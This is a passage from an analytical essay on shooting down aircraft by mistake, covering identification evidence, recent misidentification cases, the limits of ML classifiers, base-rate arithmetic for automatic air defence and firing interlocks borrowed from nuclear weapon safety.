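strength of evidence = share of attackers that show it ÷ share of innocent aircraft that show it

Suppose that no enemy aircraft can answer an IFF query and that 2 per cent of friendly military aircraft fail to answer. An enemy aircraft is then 50 times as likely as a friendly military one to give no reply (1 ÷ 0.02), so a missing reply is a serious warning. But airliners cannot answer either, so a missing reply does not help to tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner. It is therefore much stronger evidence over a battlefield closed to civil traffic than beside an airport, where it can be worthless.

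### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What a positive result shows | What its absence shows | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Almost certainly a friendly military aircraft | Nothing about a civil aircraft; a warning about a military one | Broken transponder, wrong key, reply attached to the wrong track |
| Civil transponder | Which flight or airframe is probably there | A fault, a pilot who switched it off, or a battery that cannot receive it | Wrong code, or a wrong position when satellite navigation fails |
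| Flight plan | Someone expected a flight on this route | No plan, or a plan that never reached the battery | Delays, diversions, emergencies |
| Speed and height | Which kinds of aircraft or missile are possible | The radar has lost the object or cannot see it | Different kinds overlap; a misaligned radar puts the track in the wrong place |
| Radar signature | Rough size, sometimes the type of engine | No match with any stored example | The echo changes with the viewing angle |
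| Camera image | Shape, sometimes markings | Cloud, darkness or distance | The viewer confuses size with distance |

A working transponder does not prove that an aircraft is innocent. The hijackers of United 175 changed its transponder code on 11 September 2001 but left the transponder on, according to the 9/11 Commission. A flight plan is even weaker evidence, because it records only what the crew intended before departure. An innocent aircraft may also have no flight plan or not match the one it filed, since many light aircraft may legally fly without one and airliners often leave late.

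Radar measures speed and height well, and these can rule out some possibilities, since no airliner flies at 1,500 metres per second. At lower speeds, attack drones and innocent aircraft can be hard to tell apart. A Cessna 172 cruises at about 60 metres per second, and many of the long-range propeller drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine fly at about 50. Ukraine has also turned light aircraft into attack drones, so a drone's speed, size and shape may all match those of a piloted aircraft.

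The radar echo gives some further detail about an object. It weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the same object at twice the distance returns a sixteenth of the energy. The computer can correct for distance, which the radar measures. The viewing angle is harder to correct for, because the same aircraft may return a hundred times as much energy from the side as from the front. Moving parts also shift the echo's frequency. If a propeller tip approaches the radar at 150 metres per second and the radar's wavelength is three centimetres, the shift is 2 × 150 ÷ 0.03, or 10,000 hertz. This helps to tell a propeller from a bird's wing, but is less useful for telling a propeller-driven drone from a light aircraft of the same size.

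A camera, like the eye, records shape but not distance. In October 2025, after weeks of drone alarms in Denmark, a minister's speaking notes for parliament included a warning that people were mistaking small aircraft and the lights on wind turbines for drones (Folketinget, *Samråd O om hændelsen med droneaktivitet i Københavns Lufthavn*, 2025). Ten days earlier, Danish soldiers had fired at something in the night sky.

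### Six cases from 2020 to 2026

| Case | Weapon | Who decided to fire | Official position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine International 752, Tehran, 8 January 2020 | Two Tor-M1 missiles | The battery's operator | Iran admits a mistake |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, Grozny, 25 December 2024 | Pantsir-S1, according to press reports | Not established | Russia and Azerbaijan: "unintended operation" of an air defence system |
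| Borris, Denmark, 28 September 2025 | 43 rifle shots | The duty officer | The army says it fired at drones, possibly while an airliner was passing |
| Three US F-15Es, Kuwait, 2 March 2026 | Three missiles from a fighter, according to press reports | A Kuwaiti pilot, according to the same reports | US Central Command: Kuwaiti air defences, by mistake |
| Light aircraft, Kolomna, Russia, March 2026 | Tor missile alleged | Not established | No confirmed cause |
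| Civil aircraft, Beit El, West Bank, 28 May 2026 | Not specified | Soldiers on the ground | The Israeli military admits that it mistook the aircraft for a drone |

The soldiers at Borris were guarding Ukrainian trainees, six days after drone reports had closed Copenhagen airport. The Danish Defence Command gave its first full account in *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026). At about 20.05 a member of staff noticed a flying object, and a flight-tracking service showed a commercial aircraft at 2,800 metres. Ten minutes later, people in several parts of the camp saw an object that witnesses estimated was at 150 to 200 metres. Soldiers fired at about 20.20. The night was clear, the marksmen were experienced, and they had watched the target for about five minutes.

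In that account, the airliner and the supposed drone were ten minutes apart. Danish broadcaster TV2 then found a message that a local resident had sent at 20.09: "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp." Flight data showed that a Dash 8-400 propeller airliner of the Norwegian company Widerøe had passed directly over the camp between 20.06 and 20.07, according to sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026).

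On 1 October 2026 the army revised its estimate of when the shots were fired to between 20.06 and 20.08, based on the times of a soldier's video and a telephone call. It had reached the same estimate before November 2025 but published 20.20 instead, and it does not explain why in its new account (B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026)). The army now accepts that it cannot rule out that shots were fired while the airliner was passing, according to an AFP report carried by Swissinfo, *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe*.

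The army still maintains that the soldiers fired at drones, and in a completely different direction from the airliner. According to B.T., it also argues that nobody on board was in danger, because the bullets could climb to about 1,900 metres, while the airliner flew at 2,100 metres and came no closer than 2,700 metres to the marksmen. But documents seen by the broadcaster DR describe the target as a fixed-wing, propeller-driven aircraft with white, green and red lights, which also fits the Widerøe aircraft (MTV Uutiset's *Tanskan ilmatorjunta avasi tulen*).

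An observer could easily confuse a distant airliner with a nearby drone. A Dash 8-400 has a wingspan of about 28.4 metres, so at 2,700 metres it spans 28.4 ÷ 2,700 radians, or 0.6 degrees, slightly more than the full moon. A drone with a wingspan of 1.6 to 2.1 metres would look equally wide at 150 to 200 metres. Their apparent speeds could also match. An airliner crossing the view at 120 metres per second, 2,700 metres away, moves through about the same angle each second as a drone flying at about 8 metres per second, 175 metres away.

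Witnesses told the Defence Command that the object filled most or all of a rifle sight, which counts against its being the airliner. In a sight with a six-degree field of view, the airliner would have covered a tenth of the width. But a drone at 150 to 200 metres would have needed a wingspan of 16 to 21 metres to fill the sight, so the description fits a small drone no better. The witnesses either misjudged the height or misremembered the size.

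After residents of Beit El reported several drones, the army sent troops to search. One unit fired at an aircraft on its way to Ben Gurion Airport, apparently without hitting it. The military is examining whether a police drone had prompted the residents' reports. Controllers had also moved the approach routes eastward, which brought aircraft low over the area. Arnaout and Demir (2026), writing for Anadolu Agency, take these details from The Times of Israel. If the details are correct, the soldiers' sense of what normally flew there was out of date.

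The Kolomna case is the weakest evidence of the six. Two people died when a light aircraft crashed near a missile factory south-east of Moscow. Experts who assessed the wreckage for The Sun claimed that a Tor missile had hit the aircraft, and a fellow blogger of one of the victims claimed that the pilot had filed a flight plan and had his transponder on. Dagens, a news site, reports both claims and notes that the authorities have not confirmed the cause. If both are true, a missile hit an aircraft that was doing everything a civil aircraft can do to identify itself.

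Flight 752, a Boeing 737, had just left Tehran, almost an hour late, on a night when Iran expected American retaliation for its missile attack on bases in Iraq. The aircraft was in an approved civil corridor and transmitting, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website. A Tor-M1 crew nevertheless mistook it for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied involvement for three days.

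Iran's civil aviation authority later blamed a misaligned radar. It said the crew had moved the battery and failed to realign the radar to north, which left its bearings more than 100 degrees out. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like an object approaching Tehran from elsewhere. The operator reported it, got no answer from the command centre and fired without permission. Canadian investigators objected that Iran had published little evidence for this account. If it is correct, a list of civil corridors would not have saved the aircraft, because the radar showed it outside them.

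The loss of Flight 8243 may not have been a case of misidentification. The Embraer 190, flying from Baku to Grozny in southern Russia with 67 people aboard, crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38. Trend's *Ramzan Kadyrov reiterates condolences over Baku–Grozny aircraft crash* lists the findings of Kazakhstan's preliminary report. The aircraft lost its GPS signal in Russian airspace, and the crew gave up on landing at Grozny in bad weather. The cockpit recorder then picked up two sounds from outside, 24 seconds apart. One hydraulic system failed four seconds after the first sound, and the other two failed soon after. The main flight controls failed at 05:13:32. Eight minutes later, at 05:21:42, a liaison officer told Grozny that "Operation Carpet", the Russian procedure for clearing civil aircraft from the sky, was under way.

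Defenders jam GPS signals to throw drones off course, but this can also make airliners harder to identify. An airliner that loses the signal can no longer broadcast a reliable position, so defenders lose information that would help them distinguish it from a drone.

Kazakhstan's interim report of December 2025 found no traces of explosives. It said the damage was presumably caused by fragments of a missile warhead whose origin it had not established, according to Vedomosti's *Россия и Азербайджан договорились завершить «кризис эмоций»* (2026). President Putin had already said in October that two missiles fired at Ukrainian drones exploded about ten metres from the airliner because of a technical malfunction. JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* reports his account and identifies the weapon as a Pantsir-S1. If his account is correct, the crew chose the right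 target and the missiles damaged the airliner anyway, so better identification would not have helped. But if the two recorded sounds were the explosions, two missiles malfunctioned beside the same aircraft within half a minute, which would require either a remarkable coincidence or a shared fault.

The joint statement by Russia and Azerbaijan in April 2026 refers to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" (text in Report's *Russia to pay compensation over AZAL plane crash*, 2026). The phrase could cover a faulty fuse, a mistaken order or a launch that nobody ordered. Russia's investigators closed their criminal case in December 2025 without holding anyone accountable, according to The Insider's *Moscow and Baku announce resolution of conflict over AZAL airliner*. Kazakhstan's inquiry was still open on 1 May 2026 (Report's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau*,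 2026).

Friendly fire brought down the three US F-15Es in Kuwait while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites Congressional Research Service data that count all three jets as friendly-fire losses. Sources told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets, but US Central Command would not discuss that while its investigation continued (The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot*), and Reuters could not verify it (Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*).

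The Journal's sources added that Kuwaiti forces, on high alert, declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar (Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*). An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port shortly before. IFF is meant to protect allied military aircraft like these, but it is unclear from these accounts whether anyone queried the jets or what reply they received.

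### What the cases show about automation

People reportedly made the decision in four of the six cases, and nobody has established who or what made it in the other two. The Cove infers from Flight 752 that more automation might have helped. It blames stress, poor training and a fear of failing to act, and suggests that the Tor-M1 might have classed the airliner as friendly in automatic mode. It makes the same suggestion about Iran Air 655, which an American cruiser shot down in 1988.

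The suggestion has some merit, because a computer does not panic and would compare every track with the corridors programmed into it. But a computer in automatic mode would have used the same misaligned radar. The Cove also supposes that Iranian commanders had probably set very broad conditions for treating a track as a target. In automatic mode, the system would have applied those conditions without waiting for the operator, who by Iran's account at least tried to call his superiors.

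The Kuwait case supports the same conclusion. If the forces there really declared aircraft hostile as soon as they appeared on radar, they were following a rule that a machine could have carried out. All the defenders whose circumstances are known were expecting an attack or had just suffered one. Commanders who fear an attack let their soldiers fire on weaker evidence, and they would have the same reason to set a computer to do so.

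The Borris case is the best argument for more equipment, though not for automatic fire. The Forsvarskommandoen evaluation concludes that the forces lacked equipment to measure the distance to an object and to document it in daylight and darkness. A laser rangefinder would have immediately shown whether the object was 200 or 2,700 metres away, and the duty officer would still have decided whether to fire.

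This evidence does not give an error rate for people or machines. The six cases are failures that became public, and nobody has counted the aircraft that the same crews watched and correctly left alone. The cases also cannot show how often an automatic mode would have erred, because no one has established that any of the weapons was in automatic mode.

### Machine-learning classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts objects into categories, such as airliner, bird or drone. Engineers train it on labelled examples, such as camera images, radar echoes or recordings of radio signals, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Denmark announced funding for drone defence and AI-supported decision-making in October 2025, two weeks after the shots at Borris. Such software could combine faint clues faster than a crew can, and it would not tire over a long night.

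For each new object, a typical classifier calculates a score z for every category and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

share of category i = e^(z of category i) ÷ sum of e^z over all categories

Suppose a classifier trained only on drones, birds and airliners encounters an ultralight with a pilot in it. If the scores are 4 for drone, 1 for bird and 2 for airliner, the shares come to 84, 4 and 11 per cent. The 84 per cent means only that the object resembles the drones in the training data more than it resembles the birds or the airliners, though it looks like confidence that the object is a drone. Engineers can add a category for unknown objects or a test for unfamiliar ones, but they have to tune these on examples too, and a new kind of object may resemble none of those examples.

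A single accuracy figure can hide how often a system mistakes innocent aircraft for attackers, which is the error that matters most here. If a test contains 990 drones and 10 light aircraft, a program that answers "drone" every time is 99 per cent accurate but would fire at all 10 light aircraft. A useful test reports wrongful identifications and missed drones separately, for each kind of aircraft and at each distance. Distance matters because an aircraft spans fewer pixels in a camera image when it is farther away. If each pixel covers a tenth of a metre at one kilometre, a drone two metres wide spans 20 pixels at that distance and only four at five kilometres. An airliner with a 28-metre wingspan also spans four pixels at 70 kilometres.

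Results also depend on how the engineers divide their data. Successive frames of one film are nearly identical. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, the program is tested on images much like those it was trained on, and its score is a poor guide to its performance at a new airfield in different weather. A stricter test keeps whole flights, sites and aircraft types out of the training set. Even that covers only the types somebody thought to record, and the recordings rarely include aircraft with damage, a failed transponder or an unconscious crew.

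Real alarms would be the most valuable test material, but often nobody can establish what caused them. The Danish forces logged nearly 200 sightings at their installations in two weeks, ranging from a possible glider to objects they consider drones (Forsvarskommandoen). A year later, the army and its critics still disagree about what the soldiers at Borris shot at. An engineer who labelled that object a drone would be training the program on the army's version. If the object was actually a Dash 8-400 airliner, the program might learn to mistake such aircraft for targets.

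For a hijacked airliner, even a perfect classifier would identify only the aircraft model, which air traffic control usually knows already. A missile is easier to judge because identifying it is mostly enough to predict what it will do. Sensors can therefore support Premise 3 for a missile, provided that the track belongs to a real object.

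## False alarms when real attacks are rare

Innocent flights outnumber attacks so heavily that a system that misjudged only one aircraft in a million could still be wrong almost every time it fired. Whether errors are few enough for Premise 3 therefore depends on how much traffic there is and how often attacks occur, as well as on the sensors.

### The arithmetic, and Patriot's record in Iraq

Let N be the number of innocent flights in some period, and p the chance that the system judges any one of them hostile. An automatic system fires at whatever it judges hostile, so on average:

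wrongful engagements = N × p

If A is the number of attacks in the same period and the system recognises all of them, then:

share of alarms that are real = A ÷ (A + N × p)

If the system misses some attacks, only those it recognises count towards A, and the share falls.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, compared with nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. It gives the ratio of friendly to enemy objects as 4,000 to 1. Patriot units also fired at two coalition aircraft by mistake, and three crew members died. Two errors in 41,000 flights put the chance of firing on a friendly flight at about one in 20,500, but with so few errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 6,000 to one in 170,000. Nine of the eleven engagements, or 82 per cent,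 were of real attackers.

The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per observation or per flight. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units in the field, and the Defense Science Board puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. The error rate would then be slightly less than one in a million per observation, compared with one in 20,500 per flight. A buyer can't interpret a manufacturer's promised error rate without knowing which of these it refers to. From here on, p is the chance per flight.

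### Civil airspace in peacetime

American air traffic control handles 16,191,379 flights a year, or 44,360 a day, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic By the Numbers*. Suppose a last-resort system monitored all of them, p was one in a million, and a real attack came once a decade. The attack rate is a guess. The attacks of 11 September 2001 work out at one every 25 years if counted as a single event, or one every six years if each aircraft is counted separately.

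Such a system would fire wrongly about 16 times a year. Over a decade it would shoot down 162 innocent aircraft and one attacker, so about 0.6 per cent of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, it would have to fire wrongly only once a decade, as often as attacks occur, which requires p = 0.1 ÷ 16.2 million, or about 6 in a billion.

Confusing the error rate with the chance that an alarm is wrong is known as the base-rate fallacy. In this example, an alarm is 99.4 per cent likely to be wrong even though the error rate is only one in a million. Axelsson (1999) applied the same argument to software that watches computer networks for intruders. He found that false alarms limit such software more than missed intrusions do, and that the false alarm rate has to be around one in 100,000, which may be unattainable. Air defence over the United States, where false alarms kill people,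 would need a rate some 1,600 times lower than that for half its alarms to be real.

The strength of a piece of evidence, as defined for IFF replies, leads to the same result by another route:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before it × strength of the evidence

Before any evidence, the odds that a given flight is an attack are 1 to 162 million. A clue that is 50 times as common among attackers as among innocent aircraft raises them to about 1 to 3.2 million. Four such clues raise them to 1 to 26, and a fifth raises them to about 2 to 1 in favor of an attack. But multiplying the odds by 50 for each clue is valid only if the clues are independent. One electrical fault can silence both the radio and the transponder, so the two silences together are little more evidence of an attack than one would be.

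Records of real intruders suggest that one in a million is not a pessimistic value for p. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, sends fighters to identify unauthorised aircraft and escort them away from Washington and temporary restricted areas. *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot, United States Air Force* (Guillot, 2026), by NORAD's commander, reports 77 such launches in 2025 and 136 diversions of fighters already on patrol. Together, these amount to about 13 per million flights that the FAA handled. The comparison is rough because many intruders are light aircraft that never contact a controller, and sending a fighter does not mean that anyone has judged the intruder hostile.

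| Chance of error per innocent flight | Wrongful engagements a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,500 (Patriot in Iraq) | 790 | 0.01% |
| 13 in a million (NORAD's fighter responses, if each were a shot) | 213 | 0.05% |
| 1 in a million | 16 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 8 million | 2 | 4.8% |
| 6 in a billion | 0.1 | 50% |

A further check would have to clear 92 per cent of the intruders to reduce 213 responses a year to 16 wrongful engagements, and all but one in about 2,100 to reach one wrongful engagement a decade. At present, pilots make that check by flying alongside. *Sky-high Safety Net* (2020), an article in the US military magazine The Watch, counts more than 2,000 intercepts of non-military aircraft since September 2001 and quotes a NORAD official who says the best way to assess intent is "putting eyes inside the cockpit".

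Most aircraft that enter restricted airspace do so for ordinary reasons. *Homeland Security* (D'Agostino, 2005), testimony from Congress's auditors, reports about 3,400 violations between 12 September 2001 and the end of 2004, or nearly three a day. General aviation (mostly private flying) accounted for 88 per cent of them. Pilots were avoiding bad weather, had lost their way or had not read the notices. Some were already in the air when the FAA closed the airspace around them.

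The defenders therefore affect p, because each new restriction turns some ordinary flights into violations. In June 2026, NORAD (2026) counted 15 unauthorised entries in three days into one temporary zone near Bedminster, New Jersey.

Covering fewer flights would reduce false alarms, though probably by less than the fall in traffic. Suppose the system guards a single city, with 1 per cent of the country's flights nearby and half of the attacks. If p were still one in a million, the system would fire wrongly once every six years, and 24 per cent of its alarms would be real. But p would probably be higher there, because many flights near a city head towards it and because airspace restrictions cluster around likely targets. Most violations in the eastern United States occurred around Washington, according to D'Agostino. If p near the city were ten times the national average, the system would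 fire wrongly about 1.6 times a year, and only 3 per cent of its alarms would be real.

### When expected lives favour firing

A government might tolerate many false alarms if each real one saved enough people. Suppose that an aircraft has n people aboard, that an attack would kill g people on the ground, and that P is the probability that this particular aircraft is attacking. A successful shot kills the n people aboard in either case. Holding fire costs no lives if the aircraft is innocent and n + g lives if it is not, which is an expected loss of P × (n + g). Firing therefore costs fewer expected lives when:

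P > n ÷ (n + g)

With 150 people aboard and 3,000 at risk on the ground, shooting down an aircraft saves lives on average only if the chance that it is a real attacker exceeds 150 ÷ 3,150, or about 4.8 per cent. If a system wrongly targets one flight in a million, the chance that a targeted aircraft is a real attacker is far below that threshold. If all the aircraft it hit were airliners of this size, it would kill about 24,000 innocent people in a decade to save 3,000.

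A system exactly at the threshold shoots down 20 innocent aircraft for every attacker. With one attack a decade, that means two innocent airliners a year. Over the decade, the system kills 3,000 passengers who would otherwise have landed safely and saves 3,000 people on the ground, so under the rule it breaks even.

The threshold is sensitive to its inputs, and 4.8 per cent is on the low side:

- **Deaths on the ground.** The two aircraft that struck the World Trade Center killed about 2,600 people on the ground between them. With 1,300 for one aircraft, the threshold rises to 10 per cent.
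- **Wreckage.** The Federal Constitutional Court insisted that the state must also protect the people on whom debris might fall. If the wreckage kills 100 people, firing costs 250 lives instead of 150, and the original threshold rises to 8 per cent.
- **Attacks that fail anyway.** One of the four aircraft on 11 September never reached its target. Reducing the expected deaths on the ground by a quarter for this reason raises the original threshold to 6 per cent.

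All three changes together give a threshold of 22 per cent. The threshold is lower for small aircraft, at 2 per cent for a light aircraft with only its pilot aboard and 50 people at risk below. Counting lives would therefore permit shooting down light aircraft on the weakest evidence, even though they stray most often.

### Objections to counting this way

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the argument that a hijacked airliner's passengers would die anyway. At the threshold, the argument is also false for 20 of the 21 aircraft, because the system is the only danger to the people aboard them. The low base rate also strengthens the Court's doubts about the facts, because uncertainty affects nearly every alarm rather than being an occasional difficulty for a minister.

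The formula also gives equal weight to deaths that the state causes and deaths that it fails to prevent. Someone who regards killing an innocent person as w times as bad can multiply n by w, which makes the threshold wn ÷ (wn + g). With w = 10, the threshold is 33 per cent, and a system using it would shoot down one innocent airliner every five years. This version still assumes that killing the passengers of a hijacked aircraft adds no further wrong, since they would die either way. Anyone who shares the German court's view of dignity will reject that assumption, whatever the value of w.

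Defenders of counting lives can argue that people who do not know whether they will be in the aircraft or in the tower might all accept a rule that lowers their total risk. This argument works only for a system well above the threshold, and the government has to show that its system is that good. A system at the threshold does not lower the total risk, but moves it from people in prominent buildings to people who fly.

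If an airliner has a 50% chance of being used in an attack, holding fire leads to 1,575 expected deaths in the original example, compared with 150 for firing. Anyone who refuses to weigh lives by number and would never fire at innocent passengers has to accept the higher toll, even if the attack is certain.

### How war changes the ratio

Supporters of automatic fire can reply that these are peacetime figures and that the system would operate only in war. The German ruling also concerns the use of the armed forces outside a state of war. War raises A, sometimes greatly, and the share of alarms that are real depends only on how A compares with N × p.

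Even a much less accurate system would produce few false alarms during a missile barrage in closed airspace. Suppose that 50 missiles arrive while 20 friendly aircraft are in the air, and that the system misjudges one friendly aircraft in a thousand, a rate a thousand times higher than in the civil example. The expected number of wrongful engagements would be 0.02, and 99.96 per cent of alarms would be real.

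Bertuccelli estimates that a Patriot crew that fails to launch could allow thousands of deaths, whereas shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. Bertuccelli wonders whether this imbalance explains why crews kept using automatic mode despite false targets on their screens. The expected-lives threshold has the same form when a track is either an unmanned missile or a friendly aircraft carrying n people. With n = 10 and g = 1,000, the threshold is about 1 per cent, so a crew that followed it would fire at a track that was 99 per cent likely to be friendly. That value of g suits a chemical warhead over a crowded base. For a missile that would kill 20 people, the threshold is 33 per cent.

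When traffic is mixed, a particular alarm may be unlikely to be real even if most alarms are. Operators need the probability that an alarm is real for tracks like the one on the screen. The 82 per cent in Iraq is above every threshold worked out here, but it averages over different kinds of target. All nine genuine targets were ballistic missiles. The system had classed one of the coalition aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Defense Science Board records no genuine engagement of that kind. Success against ballistic missiles was therefore no reason to trust an alarm of another type.

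A system can also kill many innocent people even when nearly all its alarms are real. A country that kept its airports open under nightly drone attack might have 100 drones and 1,000 innocent flights in its skies each night. If the system misjudged one innocent flight in 10,000, 99.9 per cent of its alarms would be real, but it would still shoot down an innocent aircraft every ten nights on average.

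War tends to raise p as well, because friendly fighters fly fast, change course without warning and return from the enemy's direction. Three American jets were mistakenly shot down over Kuwait during a mixed attack of this kind.

A terrorist attack can briefly make an alarm in civil airspace as likely to be real as one in wartime. With four hijacked aircraft among a day's 44,360 flights, and a false-alarm probability p of one in a million per flight, 99 per cent of a system's alarms would be real. But on 11 September the defenders learned that an attack was under way only when the first aircraft hit. They then received the false reports about American 11 and Delta 1989. With two false alarms and four real ones, 67 per cent of alarms would be real.

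The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to Iraq. It expected later wars to involve missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time, and recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

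## Technical limits on when the system can fire

A trigger rule needs interlocks to enforce it. These are devices or software checks that block firing until a separate condition is met. Premise 4 requires them to keep working when other parts of the system fail. But most interlocks also raise the risk of blocking a shot during a real attack, which would defeat the purpose of a last-resort system.

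### The always/never problem

Designers of nuclear weapons face the same conflict. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule. The two requirements need different engineering. Reliability is the probability that a weapon works as designed in the conditions of its intended use. Safety concerns how the weapon fails, and it must hold in a crash, fire or lightning strike even if nobody intervenes.

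Before a nuclear weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per serious accident. The American armed forces also quantify the reliability of command procedures. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) quotes a military instruction that defines it as the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out.

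To achieve "never", designers enclose the critical parts of the weapon in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The firing signal has to pass through two strong links, which are switches that stay blocked until each receives its own complex pattern of pulses. Neither lightning nor static electricity produces such a pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. One pattern represents human intent, and a person has to enter it because the weapon does not store it. The other usually comes from sensors that check whether the warhead is following its expected flight path. The links are independent, so a flaw that defeats one leaves the other working.

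A hot enough fire could destroy a strong link, so designers add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature or force. Ideally it sits beside the strong link, so that both are exposed to the same fire. The weak link then fails first, and the weapon can no longer detonate when the strong link is destroyed.

Coded locks stop unauthorised people from using a weapon. A permissive action link blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code, and missile and submarine crews cannot launch without a code from outside.

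Air defence can use only some of these nuclear safety methods. A nuclear weapon that no longer works is safe, so its designers can arrange for serious damage to disable it. But an air defence battery has to keep working to stop a missile, so a weak link that disabled a launcher at the first sign of battle damage would leave its crew undefended in the middle of an attack.

The strong link for human intent is even harder to copy, because no person is involved at the moment an automatic system fires. Someone could arm the system beforehand by entering a code, but that code would authorise shots at whatever later met the trigger rule, and the person entering it would know nothing about the particular aircraft.

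### What each interlock can and cannot stop

| Interlock | Stops | Does not stop | Cost in missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, height and speed | Shots at traffic outside the limits | Shots at false tracks or wrong positions inside them | Attackers outside the limits, such as slow drones |
| Preset engagement rules | Automatic shots at kinds of target nobody approved | Errors in situations the authors did not foresee | Attacks of an unforeseen kind |
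| Automatic IFF challenge | Shots at friendly aircraft whose reply arrives | Shots at civil aircraft, or at friends whose reply is lost | Very few |
| Agreement between independent sensors | Shots caused by a fault in one sensor | Shots at innocent aircraft that all the sensors track correctly | Attacks that one sensor cannot see |
| Arming keys and two-person control | Activation by accident or by one person | Errors after arming | Attacks that come before arming |
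| Limits on shots and time armed | Long runs of errors | The first error | Large salvos, and attacks after the time has run out |
| Abort in flight | Errors that someone notices within seconds | Errors that nobody reports in time | Attackers that someone wrongly spares |

**Limits on area, height and speed.** The software compares each track with fixed boundaries and blocks any shot outside them. A minimum speed protects airliners best. A minimum of 400 metres per second for automatic fire would exclude every airliner now in service, even one with a strong tailwind.

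A minimum target speed of 200 metres per second would have protected Ukraine International Flight 752 even if the Tor-M1's radar was misaligned, as Iran says. Misalignment changes the bearing of everything the radar tracks but not the measured speed, and the Boeing 737 was climbing at well under 200 metres per second. A limit on area could have failed, because the same fault can make an aircraft in a permitted corridor appear to be in the firing zone.

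The minimum speed also prevents the system from firing at most cruise missiles, which fly about as fast as airliners, and at all propeller drones. It does not protect against false tracks either. The false ballistic missile track that led a Patriot unit to shoot down an F-18 in 2003 would have been fast enough to pass any such limit.

The US Navy programs its Aegis ships with statements that activate automatic defences under preset conditions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Killer Robots and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre gives the example of a flood of very fast missiles coming in just above the water. Land systems can work similarly. The Cove describes commanders deriving parameters from the rules of engagement, the criteria for a hostile target and identification friend-or-foe information. One set of parameters might use semi-automatic mode against aircraft in a confusing situation,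 and another might use automatic mode against cruise missiles.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a formal version of this, modelled on the instructions patients leave in case they can no longer decide about their own treatment. Commanders would first work through the system's decisions in slowed-down simulations, then authorise its later actions in a written directive and remain accountable for them. Devitt does not specify what limits the directive should contain, and leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for it to work. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because patients decide only about their own bodies, while the directive could affect airline passengers who never agreed to it.

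Setting a system's parameters in advance does not amount to approving a particular shot, although The Cove claims that it keeps a human "in the loop" in every mode. Scharre considers supervision during the engagement essential. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he contrasts defensive modes that a person can switch off with an imaginary uncrewed Aegis ship facing enemy territory in its "auto-special" setting. He considers the uncrewed ship vastly riskier.

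**Automatic IFF challenge.** Aegis cruisers send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query before every missile shot, and a friendly reply blocks the launch. Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three of these ships, describes this safeguard in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial account. The check causes few missed attacks, since an enemy should not be able to send a valid reply.

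An IFF lock stops protecting friendly aircraft if it breaks, because the launcher is free to fire unless it receives a friendly reply. A strong link is safer in this respect because it blocks the weapon until the right signal arrives, even if a wire is cut. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, whose IFF was faulty, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea.

Engineers could add a lock that tests the IFF equipment. The system might query a friendly transponder at a known position every ten seconds and block automatic fire whenever it got no reply. A broken IFF set would then cause missed attacks instead of wrongful engagements, but civil aircraft would still have no protection.

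**Agreement between independent sensors.** The system fires only if, say, two radars at different sites report the same object in the same place. Interference at one site is unlikely to create a matching false track at the other, and a misaligned radar would report a different position from a correctly aligned one. However, the system has to wait until both sensors detect the target. If the second radar first detects a sea-skimming missile at 12 kilometres, and the missile is flying at 700 metres per second, 17 seconds remain before impact, whereas the first radar could have detected it with 39 seconds left. Agreement between sensors also doesn't establish intent. Additional radars would have confirmed that the Helios airliner was flying towards Athens, but not whether anyone on board intended an attack.

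**Arming keys and two-person control.** The American two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two cleared people to be present, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised action. An air defence battery could use two keys to connect the launcher to its firing circuit, placed too far apart for one person to turn both. Until both are turned, a physical gap in the circuit blocks any launch command, even if the software is faulty.

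Keys suit missile defence, where a crew can turn them when it expects an attack. They undermine the case for automatic fire against a hijacked airliner, because if two people have time to turn their keys after the aircraft heads for the city, they may well have time to decide for themselves whether to shoot it down.

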